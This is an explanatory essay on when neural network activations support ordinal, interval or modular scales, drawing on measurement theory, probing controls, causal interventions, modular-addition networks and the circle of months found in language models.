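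No published study appears to have applied the full test to a network's activations. The test involves naming the relations on both sides, checking the axioms, working out the permissible transformations, and then intervening to see whether the network uses what the encoding preserves. Mallory requires that the network use the encoding but does not include scale types. Pohl and colleagues cover both decoding and use, but their measure of sensitivity cannot distinguish an ordered set of months from a shuffled one.

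## Why a good geometric fit can prove little

The test in the last section lets the researcher choose the relation among activations. This is its main weakness, because a researcher with enough freedom can find almost any structure in almost any activations. Philosophers met the same problem a century ago, in a debate about what we can learn from physics.

### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the external world, meaning how things are related but not what they are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that this would be almost no knowledge at all. "Any collection of things can be organized so as to have the structure M", he wrote, provided it contains the right number of things. We can pair the elements of M with the things one to one, and call two things related whenever their partners in M are.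 This relation is only a list of pairs, so it exists whatever the things are like. As Ioannis Votsis explains in *Is Structure Not Enough*, Newman concluded that on Russell's view experiments could discover only how many things there are.

Any twelve distinct activations can therefore be given a relation that matches the cyclic order of the months. We can assign the months to them in any way, one each, and define "one step on" as the relation that holds from the activation labelled January to the one labelled February, from February to March, and so on back to January. This relation matches "one month after" perfectly, as it would if we had labelled twelve random vectors or twelve pebbles instead.

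The usual solution is to restrict which relations count. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, take from Steven French and James Ladyman the idea that a relation is more than a list of pairs. They argue that "is taller than" and "is neither shorter than nor the same height as" are different relations, even though they hold of exactly the same pairs. Their own solution borrows Rudolf Carnap's "founded" relations, which are physical relations that people can experience. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of Russell that show why the restriction matters. If we know only that some relations or other have a given structure, we know only how many objects there are, but we know far more if we know how the actual relations between the objects are structured.

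For activations, the natural candidates are geometric relations, such as one activation being further along a given direction than another. These relations hold whether or not anybody has labelled the activations with months, so a researcher who allows only them can no longer define a calendar by listing pairs. But a space with thousands of dimensions has so many directions that the researcher regains most of the freedom to choose relations that fit the months.

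### Any twelve points can make a circle

Suppose the researcher allows only *affine maps*, which take each activation x to Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Linear probes are of this kind. Let x₁, …, x_N be activations in d dimensions, and let y₁, …, y_N be any targets at all. Assume that the activations are *affinely independent*, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space through the others. Three such points are not on one line, and four are not in one plane. This requires d to be at least N − 1. An affine map then sends every activation exactly to its target:

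1. Take the differences vᵢ = xᵢ − x_N for i from 1 to N − 1. Affine independence means that these vectors are linearly independent.
2. A linear map can take any values we like on linearly independent vectors. Choose A so that Avᵢ = yᵢ − y_N, and let A send every direction at right angles to all the vᵢ to zero.
3. Set b = y_N − Ax_N.

The map sends the last activation, x_N, to Ax_N + b = y_N. It sends every other activation xᵢ to Axᵢ + b = Avᵢ + Ax_N + b = (yᵢ − y_N) + y_N = yᵢ.

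The argument holds for any targets. With even a little random noise, twelve month centroids in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a language model's activations, are almost certain to be affinely independent. Some affine map therefore puts them on a perfect circle in calendar order, and another puts them on a perfect circle in alphabetical order. A map to two coordinates has 8,194 adjustable parameters (two for each dimension, plus two for b), while twelve targets give only 24 equations. The same holds for activations for 26 numbers, so a linear probe fitted to that few can match a linear or a logarithmic spacing equally well. The toy network in the last section failed the interval test only because its three vectors lay on one line and so were not affinely independent.

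If a fit may use any affine map, then in measurement theory only relations that all such maps preserve can count as information about the activations. For affinely independent points, the only such relation is "same or different", so a perfect fit to twelve centroids supports only a nominal scale, however round the circle looks. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove a closely related result: standardising n points in n − 1 or more dimensions, so that all coordinates have equal variance and none are correlated, always produces the same regular figure. Every point in that figure is equally far from every other, so twelve months standardised in this way keep no information about their order in the calendar.

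A good fit can prove little even if the projection must be orthogonal, meaning a flat view of the points from one angle. Pires and Branco prove that n points in n − 1 or more dimensions have a view that matches any two-dimensional arrangement, up to an affine transformation that might turn a circle into an ellipse. With thousands of spare dimensions, a view can also show a true circle, although it may be tiny compared with the overall spread of the points. Pires and Branco demonstrated their result on 400 photographs of faces with 10,304 pixels each, and on 62 tissue samples with measurements of 2,000 genes.

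The freedom to reproduce any chosen shape shrinks gradually as the number of dimensions falls. When Pires and Branco kept only 10 to 60 random genes, they could no longer reproduce every shape they liked, but the two-group split they were looking for was still noticeable with ten. This freedom disappears when points vastly outnumber dimensions. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) cites a 1984 proof that, under mild conditions, every low-dimensional projection then looks like the same bell-shaped cloud.

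Recording thousands of prompts for each month may not reach that safe extreme, because there are only twelve months. If the activations form twelve tight clusters, an affine map can still send them to any twelve places. Activations from new sentences would land in the same places as the old ones, so even the circle with the months in alphabetical order would pass a test on unseen sentences.

### Projections chosen without labels

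A projection chosen without using the labels doesn't have this freedom. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It doesn't use the month names, so it can't be fitted to calendar order. If the first two components still show the months in calendar order round a ring, we can calculate how likely that would be by chance.

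Twelve items can be arranged in 12! sequences. On a ring, the starting point doesn't matter, so 12 of these sequences give the same order, or 24 if mirror images count as the same. Counting mirror images as the same leaves 12!/(12 × 2) = 19,958,400 cyclic orders for the twelve months and 7!/(7 × 2) = 360 for the seven weekdays. If every order were equally likely, the months would fall into calendar order about once in twenty million tries.

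The number of tries matters, though. A researcher who plots every pair of the first ten components in each of 32 layers looks at 45 × 32 = 1,440 plots. About four would show the weekdays in the right order by chance. For the months, the expected number is only 1/13,860. A ring of months is therefore strong evidence of order even after some searching, but a ring of weekdays is strong evidence only if the researcher chose the layer and components in advance.

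Even then, the ring might arise just because neighbouring months appear in similar sentences, even if the network does no arithmetic with them. Suppose that, as a result, the similarity between two months' activations depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, and falls steadily with that distance. The first two principal components are then the cosine and sine of the month's position, and the months form an evenly spaced circle. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, similarly warn neuroscientists that PCA optimises one statistical property, the variance, and that the most intuitive reading of the resulting picture can be wrong.

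### Held-out values and shuffled labels

Researchers who fit a map to labels can test it on values they left out of the fit. Suppose they fit a circle to every month except April, and April's activation lies roughly halfway between March's and May's. An affine map preserves midpoints, so it will place April roughly halfway between March and May, a little inside the circle. That is nearly right for the calendar circle. On the alphabetical circle, March and May are neighbours and April belongs at least a third of the way round from them, so the prediction is badly wrong. Leaving out months therefore distinguishes the two circles, which leaving out sentences could not do. The same precaution applies to supervised multidimensional scaling, which looks for a projection whose distances match a shape chosen beforehand.

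A prediction's accuracy should be judged against what the same procedure achieves with meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made this comparison standard for probes. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the *control task*, they assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag the same in every sentence. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between real and random accuracy, which Hewitt and Liang call *selectivity*, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The second probe could have learned nearly any labelling, so its success on the real tags is much less informative.

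The control task for months would give each month a random place on the circle. By the derivation above, a linear probe fitted to all twelve centroids also fits these random places perfectly, so its selectivity is zero. The activations may still encode the calendar order, but this fit cannot reveal it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar result with parts of speech. One probe reached 74.48% on random tags, and the researchers came to doubt that only the probe could be responsible for such a score. The geometry supports their doubt, because activations that keep words well apart make any labelling of those words easy to learn.

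For a quantity, it is more useful to compare errors on held-out values. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) scores probes for continuous targets with 1 − (error with real labels)/(error with shuffled labels), where the shuffled error is averaged over ten shuffles. The score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than it would with shuffled labels. Pires and Branco recommend a similar check with artificial data. In their example, several methods for finding outliers had flagged tissue samples as suspicious, and one of these methods had flagged 10 of the 40 tumours. On simulated data with no special outliers, the same method typically flagged 12 of 40, although it was designed to flag about one.

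A control can also target a particular rival explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the step. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations from the same step. All 50 probes still scored higher than their controls. The average lead was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B activations and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B activations, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. In the months example, a rival explanation is that the ring reflects only the four seasons. Shuffling the three months within each season gives 1,296 labellings that keep the seasons intact, and the real calendar order should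 predict held-out months better than nearly all of them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but high selectivity does not establish the type of scale. Parts of speech have no order, so even a very selective probe for them supports only a nominal scale.

### Relations that the network uses

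The stricter definition in the last section also requires the network's later computation to depend on the relation. This rules out many relations, since later layers are unlikely to use, for example, a ring of months in alphabetical order. But it rules out fewer than one might expect if the researcher also searches for the intervention used to test that dependence.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular form of the causal test. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an internal variable and trains an *alignment map*, which picks out the part of the activation that is supposed to hold that variable. The network passes if swapping this part between two prompts changes its output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions and with no limit on the map's complexity, any network that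 solves a task passes for any algorithm that solves it. In their experiments, even language models with random, untrained weights scored 100% on the causal test when the task was to work out who had received something. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. With linear maps, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

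Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) imagines a language model with one extra neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and has no effect on anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map that reads along a line at 45 degrees to both mixes the two, so swapping "man" for "woman" through the map makes the verb plural. The test result then suggests a link between gender and verb number that the model never uses.

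They found a real case in Llama 3.1 8B, in the "carry the one" step of addition. Swapping the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation of the activations could not achieve this reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could. When the researchers deleted those two dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The dimensions could control the answer, but the model hardly needed them to produce it. (This is strong evidence rather than proof, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part.)

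A projection of a network's activations may arrange the months in a ring. If someone trained that projection until swapping May for August gave the right answers, successful swaps are weak evidence about how the network normally works. They are much stronger evidence if the projection came from PCA, which doesn't use the answers, and if deleting the ring impairs the network's calendar arithmetic.

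### How much a few values can fix

Even if the order survives all these checks, the spacing may still be undetermined, as it was for rods that were compared but never laid end to end. With three values a, b and c in order, the step from b to c can be any positive multiple of the step from a to b. Knowing that the second step is larger restricts the multiple to values above 1, and knowing that the steps are equal fixes it at 1. When all the steps between neighbours a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on are equal, every assignment that preserves this has the form φ(aᵢ) = φ(a₀) + iδ, so only the starting point and the step size δ are free. Even a few equally spaced values therefore fix an interval scale. On a circle of twelve, equal steps in the right cyclic order leave only the starting point free.

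Rizza points out that a finite set of observations can satisfy some axioms, and the process behind it can satisfy the rest, without any assignment of numbers fitting the observations. We can test whether an assignment exists by writing every observed comparison as an inequality and checking whether one set of numbers satisfies them all. Measured steps between activations are never exactly equal, so for activations we would list the comparisons between steps that hold clearly despite the noise, then find all the spacings consistent with them. If these include both a linear and a logarithmic spacing, the data support neither over the other.

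### Objections to the theory itself

The theory has critics, and some of their arguments apply to activations. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), Michell distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures to estimate its amount. He argues that psychologists skipped the scientific task by adopting a special definition of measurement, and in a later paper he calls psychometrics, the science of mental testing, a "pathology of science" for hiding the omission. He partly blames the representational theory. In *Representational measurement theory: Is its number up?* (2021), he writes that Stevens used the theory's view of measurement as numerical coding to endorse psychology's ambition to be a quantitative science.

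Fitting a probe and reporting its accuracy is Michell's instrumental task. The scientific task still requires testing whether equal distances along a direction amount to equal differences in the variable for the network. Activations being numbers doesn't settle this, because it shows only that the coordinates are quantitative. Michell's criticism is therefore a good reason to test equal steps directly, but not to give up on homomorphisms, since the representational theory specifies the conditions for equal steps.

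A second objection is that the choice of number system can be a convention. *The Conventionality of Real Valued Quantities* considers extensive structures in which any two objects are whole multiples of some common part. Such a structure has a homomorphism into the positive fractions, and also into the positive reals, since every fraction is a real number. Nothing about the objects favours either system. Some realists also require every number to correspond to a possible value of the quantity. A conventional choice would then settle a question of fact, because choosing the reals would imply that some pairs of lengths have no common part, while choosing the fractions would imply that every pair has one.

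Researchers take a similar step when they draw a smooth curve through twelve centroids and say that the network represents months on a continuous circle. Twelve months need only twelve positions. The curve also contains points between August and September, but drawing it doesn't show whether those points represent anything in the network, such as a date in late August. Finding out requires steering activations to those points and observing what the network does.

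In *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, Heilmann (2015) responds to critics by suggesting that the theory be treated as a library of theorems about when numbers can represent relations, rather than as a complete account of measurement. One can then apply the theorems to a language model without claiming that the model measures anything. The theorems specify which relations among activations would justify an interval scale, and experiments are needed to test whether those relations hold.

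Rizza objects that calling the theory a library makes it sound detached from research, when much of it grew out of particular experiments in psychology. He also points out that the library's codes need not be homomorphisms. One could send the positions of three islands as a string of 35 zeros and ones. Because 35 is 5 × 7, the receiver can arrange the string into a grid of five rows and seven columns. The string conveys the map without resembling one. A network could likewise store the month without any simple relation among its activations matching the relations among months. Failing the test for a scale would then show only that the activations lack the tested arrangement, and a later layer might still recover every month correctly.

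## Networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, so 5 + 4 is 2 mod 7. Researchers have trained many small networks to do only this. These networks are the simplest place to test a scale claim because researchers know in advance which operation the network must preserve. Each number also has a single activation at the first layer, called its *embedding*, so researchers don't need to average over sentences.

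The input is usually *one-hot*, meaning that the number 5 is a list of p entries with a 1 in the place reserved for 5 and zeros everywhere else. Any two such lists are equally far apart, so the input distinguishes the numbers without ordering them. Any structure beyond a nominal scale has to come from the sums in the training data.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind language models, to add mod 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the others, and it took about 10,000 passes through the data before it could answer nearly all of those too. Nanda and colleagues then worked out its method from the weights. It places each number n on a circle, at

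e(n) = (cos wn, sin wn), with w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the circle's *frequency*. If we mark p equally spaced positions on the circle, adding 1 to n moves the point for n by k positions. This network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Adding two numbers now means adding their angles, wa and wb. The embeddings contain only the cosines and sines of these angles, but the angle-addition identities turn them into the cosine and sine of the sum:

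cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, called a *logit*, which compares the angle of c with the angle of the sum:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc.

This equals 1 when c is a + b mod p, and is smaller for every other c. On a single circle the margin is tiny, because the wrong answer in the next position scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998. Adding the scores from several circles widens the margin, since two numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another. If the five circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number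 of random frequencies needed for a good margin grows no faster than the logarithm of p.

The embeddings have 128 dimensions, so an affine map could arrange almost any 113 of them in a perfect circle. Nanda and colleagues instead split the embeddings into waves of every frequency from 1 to 56. Only six frequencies had any appreciable size, whereas random embeddings would spread roughly evenly over all 56. They also found evidence of the trigonometric identities in the last layer of neurons, where the activation along one direction was close to 44.6 cos wa · cos wb − 43.6 sin wa · sin wb, with k = 14. The two coefficients nearly fit the identity for the cosine, which requires them to have equal size and opposite sign. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers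 shown as pictures.

### Clock, pizza and torus

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and found that some networks seemed to use another. The identities multiply a cosine of a by a cosine of b, and attention can do this multiplication. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could not, and trained the network to add mod 59. It still placed numbers on circles, but it worked with the midpoint of the two embeddings:

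½(e(a) + e(b)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 9 + 9 all make 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. These lines divide the disc into slices, like a pizza, and the network only has to determine which slice the midpoint is in.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre, as is the midpoint between 1 and 7, but their sums modulo 12 are 6 and 8. The pizza algorithm's scores therefore contain an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the formula with this factor explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores,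 compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one computation. A pair of numbers has two angles, u for a and v for b. All such pairs together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which fits into four coordinates. Modular addition is then a map from the torus to a circle:

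(cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v) → (cos(u + v), sin(u + v)).

They hypothesize that all these networks approximate this map and differ only in the steps between. The first neurons after the attention compute roughly cos(u + φ) + cos(v + ψ), where each neuron has its own fixed shifts φ and ψ. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the neurons depend on the pair only through e(a) + e(b), and their activations fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the two shifts vary independently, the neurons retain all four coordinates and their activations form a torus, of which the disc is a projection. The clock's circle cannot appear at this layer in either case, because each neuron adds a function of a to a function of b and never multiplies them.

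To test this, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The shifts nearly matched in most neurons whether the attention was fixed or learned, and varied widely only in a design that concatenated the two embeddings. They also downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance among the neurons for one circle, and plotting those components gave a disc.

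This is good evidence that supposed clock networks pass through a disc, although they are not quite the same as pizza networks. With learned attention, a few neurons compute the clock's product terms, and the two designs still differ clearly on a measure of whether the answer is equally sensitive to both embeddings. The dispute doesn't affect the scale type, because on every account the numbers start on circles and the final scores peak at the angle of a + b.

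### Seven numbers on a circle

It is tempting to picture these circles as clock faces with the numbers in order. For most frequencies they aren't. With p = 7 and k = 3, each number n goes to position 3n mod 7:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Angle in degrees | 0 | 154 | 309 | 103 | 257 | 51 | 206 |

The numbers appear around the circle in the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, so 0 sits between 5 and 2, and 1 is almost opposite it. Addition still works if positions are counted from 0. Adding 0 leaves a number's position unchanged. To add 2 and 4, the network adds their positions, 6 and 5, and gets 11, which is position 4 after a full turn, where 6 sits. To add 5 and 4, it adds positions 1 and 5 and gets position 6, where 2 sits, and 2 is 9 mod 7.

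This circle does not preserve the cyclic order of the numbers. Going around it from 0, one reaches 3 before 1, although 1 comes first in numerical order.

Multiplying by 3 is an automorphism of addition mod 7, because 3(a + b) = 3a + 3b, but it scrambles the order, as multiplying by 5 did for twelve points on a circle. Any multiplier u that shares no factor with p also gives an automorphism. If p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 qualifies, and all except 1 and p − 1 separate neighbours.

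A circle of frequency k is therefore the circle of frequency 1 with the numbers relabelled. McCracken and colleagues use this to compare neurons with different frequencies. They renumber the inputs so that every neuron has frequency 1, and neurons that looked unrelated then respond in the same way.

Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images, so there are 56 different circles for p = 113. Only one has consecutive numbers next to each other. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five others, on which neighbouring numbers differ by 8, 42, 11, 35 and 50. Combining the circles doesn't restore the order. If all five are the same size, the numbers closest together in the whole embedding differ by 16, and consecutive numbers are further apart than most pairs.

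The task doesn't favour numerical order. The full addition table is the same after relabelling, so training only on sums doesn't push a network towards one circle over another. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that any nonzero frequencies will work when p is an odd prime and the network has enough neurons. In practice, the frequencies a network learns depend on chance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks of 512 neurons to add mod 23. Each neuron began with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended with one, usually a frequency that started out strong, with its input and output waves already well aligned.

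If p is not prime, some frequencies put several numbers at the same point on the circle. With p = 12 and k = 4, for example, 0, 3, 6 and 9 share a point. Correct sums still hold on this circle, but some wrong ones, such as 1 + 1 = 5, also appear to hold. A second circle with k = 3 groups the numbers differently, and the two circles together identify every number from 0 to 11. This follows from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks follow an approximate version of the theorem even when p is prime, with each neuron responding to a group of numbers that are close together on its own circle.

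### The scale without an order

The scale these circles support is addition mod p with a fixed zero and no order. Its permissible transformations are

φ′ ≡ uφ (mod p), where u has no factor in common with p.

They resemble the changes of unit, φ′ = αφ, that define a ratio scale. Zero stays where it is, and where 1 goes determines where every other number goes. But a change of unit keeps rods in order of length, while most values of u change the order of the numbers. On this scale, it is meaningful to say that one number is twice another or that two numbers add up to zero, but not that one number is next to another or larger than it. The scale is therefore weaker than that of cyclic addition with a direction round the circle, which allows no such changes once the full turn has a value.

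A researcher who knows k can recover the order of the numbers from the circle, but only by choosing which turn counts as "next". For p = 7, a turn of 154 degrees gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. A turn of 51 degrees gives another order, 0, 5, 3, 1, and neither turn has a special role in a network that only adds. This would be different if a later layer had to find the next number or compare two numbers. The months are therefore a harder case, since a language model learns them from text that often lists them in order.

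The choice of relation can also hide structure. Researchers who studied networks trained to multiply mod p found a mixture of nearly all frequencies and concluded that multiplication needed a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the analysis, which looked for waves in n itself. Mod 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and back to 1, so every number except 0 has an exponent, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents mod 6. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Their exponents add up to 6, which is 0 mod 6, so 2 × 4 is 3⁰, or 1, mod 7. Arranging the numbers by exponent reveals a few clean frequencies. These circles preserve multiplication, their fixed point is 1 instead of 0, and the numerical order is again lost.

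### Removing the circles

Deleting a network's circles can show whether the network uses them. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the five circles correspond to ten directions among the last neurons, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Deleting these ten directions raised the loss, a measure of error, from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping the ten directions and deleting everything else halved the original loss. The dimensions that appeared to control the carry in Llama's addition failed this kind of test, since the model added almost as well without them.

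Early in training, the same network relied on memorised answers and did not use its circle. During its first 1,400 passes through the data, it learned to answer the training pairs correctly, and its loss on those pairs fell even with the five frequencies deleted.

Circles can also be visible in a network's embeddings while contributing little to its accuracy. A plot of the embeddings from the fixed-attention network that Zhong and colleagues examined shows six circles. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three gave only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the weaker three helped earlier in training, by covering pairs on opposite sides of the main circles, and then lost that role.

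Deleting a circle shows that the network depends on it, but not that the network uses it to add. The pattern of errors is more informative. With only one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The midpoint method predicts this failure for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, whereas a memorised table of answers gives no reason to expect it.

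To test the operation itself, He and colleagues trained a network whose neurons apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. After training, they swapped ReLU for other functions and left all the weights, including the waves in them, unchanged. With the absolute value or the square, the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing among 23 answers. To add, the network therefore needs a function that can turn the combined waves into the angle of the sum, as well as numbers on circles.

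Not all successful networks have clean circles either. Zhong and colleagues found them in only 34% of their one-layer transformers, although the others also answered every test pair correctly. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line in a rearranged order or on a twisted curve. The criterion was strict. Each of the first four principal components had to be almost a pure wave, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one component would fail. Still, perfect accuracy on modular addition doesn't by itself show that a network uses a circle.

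Steering could directly test whether the numbers are in numerical order around the circle. On the circle with p = 7 and k = 3, rotating a's embedding forward by one position gives the embedding of a + 5. If the network uses this circle as described, its answer should change from a + b to a + b + 5. An answer of a + b + 1 would mean that the numbers are in numerical order.

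## The circle of months

Language models learn the months from ordinary text and can answer questions like "What month is six months after August?", which require addition modulo 12. Researchers have found the months arranged in a circle inside several language models, but at least one model adds by some method other than moving around the circle.

### Finding the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes without specifying them in advance. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. If a concept fills a plane, the autoencoder tends to learn many vectors in that plane, so grouping vectors that point in similar directions can recover the plane. They sorted about 25,000 vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2, a small, early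 language model, into 1,000 groups and inspected about 500 of the groups by eye. In one group, the months lay around a circle in calendar order. They also found a circle of months in Mistral 7B, where words such as "winter" fell between December and January.

For each plot, the researchers chose the principal components that showed the circle most clearly. That gave them some freedom, but not enough to explain the result. Even if all 500 groups had contained months, and the researchers had checked all six pairs of the first four components, calendar order would appear by chance in only about one in 6,650 such searches. The months also cluster near the corners of a regular twelve-sided figure, which suggests the equal steps that a cyclic interval scale requires. A plot is only rough evidence for equal steps, though.

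Engels and colleagues also wanted to show that the circle is one feature and not two. Many researchers had assumed that an activation is a sum of one-dimensional features, each with its own direction. On the definition in the paper, a feature with several dimensions is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they divide into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

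- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The feature is a mixture, in which b stays at zero for some share of the inputs. An example is a set of separate directions for breeds of dog, only one of which is active at a time.

The two coordinates of a point on a circle are never independent, however the axes are rotated, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. A circle is also a poor mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, so b can be zero for only a few months at once. Noisy activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely each group fit them. They computed the smallest mutual information between a and b over many rotations, and the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. On a combined score, the months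 ranked 28th of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

This criterion doesn't test for a scale. A circle with the months in alphabetical order would score just as well.

### Replacing one month with another

To see whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 144 prompts like "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", covering every month and every number from one to twelve. Llama 3 8B got 143 right and Mistral 7B got 125. Of Mistral's 19 errors, 17 were one month too early. GPT-2 got 10 right, fewer than the 12 expected from guessing months at random, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

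They then intervened on the two larger models at the position of the month's name:

1. They reduced the activations at that position to their first five principal components.
2. They fitted a linear probe from these five coordinates to the cosine and sine of the month's place on the circle.
3. They set the activation's circle coordinates to the ideal point for a different month, and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts.

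With only five inputs, the probe has ten adjustable numbers for 24 equations, so it can't fit an arbitrary arrangement of the months.

Each of the 144 prompts had eleven replacements, giving 1,584 interventions per model. In the early layers, setting the circle coordinates shifted the answer towards the new month almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. Setting the coordinates usually worked better than replacing the five components and leaving the rest alone, perhaps because the rest still carried the old month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the month to the end of the prompt.

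The later layers can therefore recover the month from its position on the circle alone. This is strong evidence that they use the position, but not that they use the order or spacing of the months. A later layer with a separate stored response to each of twelve positions would pass the same test, even if the positions were out of order or unevenly spaced. Engels and colleagues suggested that the models might add with the clock or pizza algorithm, but did not demonstrate this for months.

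### How text produces a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how the statistics of text can produce the circle without any arithmetic. They studied word embedding models, which are older and simpler than language models and give each word one vector based only on which words appear near it. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities, the vectors depend on

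Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

This is zero for words that occur independently and positive for words that tend to occur together. The dot product of two words' vectors is roughly their entry in M.

Suppose that, for two months, M depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so that Mᵢⱼ = m(i − j). Multiplying M by a wave then gives the same wave back, rescaled:

Σⱼ m(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), with λₖ = Σ_d m(d) cos(2πkd/12).

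Both sums run over the twelve months, k is the number of cycles per year, and the same equation holds for sines. The waves are therefore the principal components of the months' vectors, and λₖ is the variance along each.

For example, let m be 3 for a month with itself and drop by 1 with each month of distance, down to −3 for months half a year apart. Then λ₁ is 14.9, λ₃ is 2, λ₅ is 1.1 and the others are zero. The cosine and sine with one cycle per year carry 83% of the variance, and plotting them gives an evenly spaced circle in calendar order. The remaining waves bend the circle slightly out of its plane. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months in Wikipedia falls off roughly exponentially with distance, which also makes the slowest wave the largest.

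The predicted shape matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, except for "May", whose other meaning distorts its vector. It also matched activations in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, although the proofs cover only word embeddings. In Gemma, "May" was on the circle when the prompt made clear that it was a month.

The circle can form without months appearing near each other in text. When Karkada and colleagues erased all associations between months from M, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order. Other words supply the missing information. For instance, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those among musical chords, and recovers the circle of months as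 a special case.

All this assumes that the associations between months stay the same when every month moves forward by the same amount. These shifts are the rotations that a cyclic interval scale permits. But the associations also stay the same if the calendar runs backwards, because the association between June and July is the same as that between July and June. A network therefore can't learn from these statistics alone which direction around the circle is "later".

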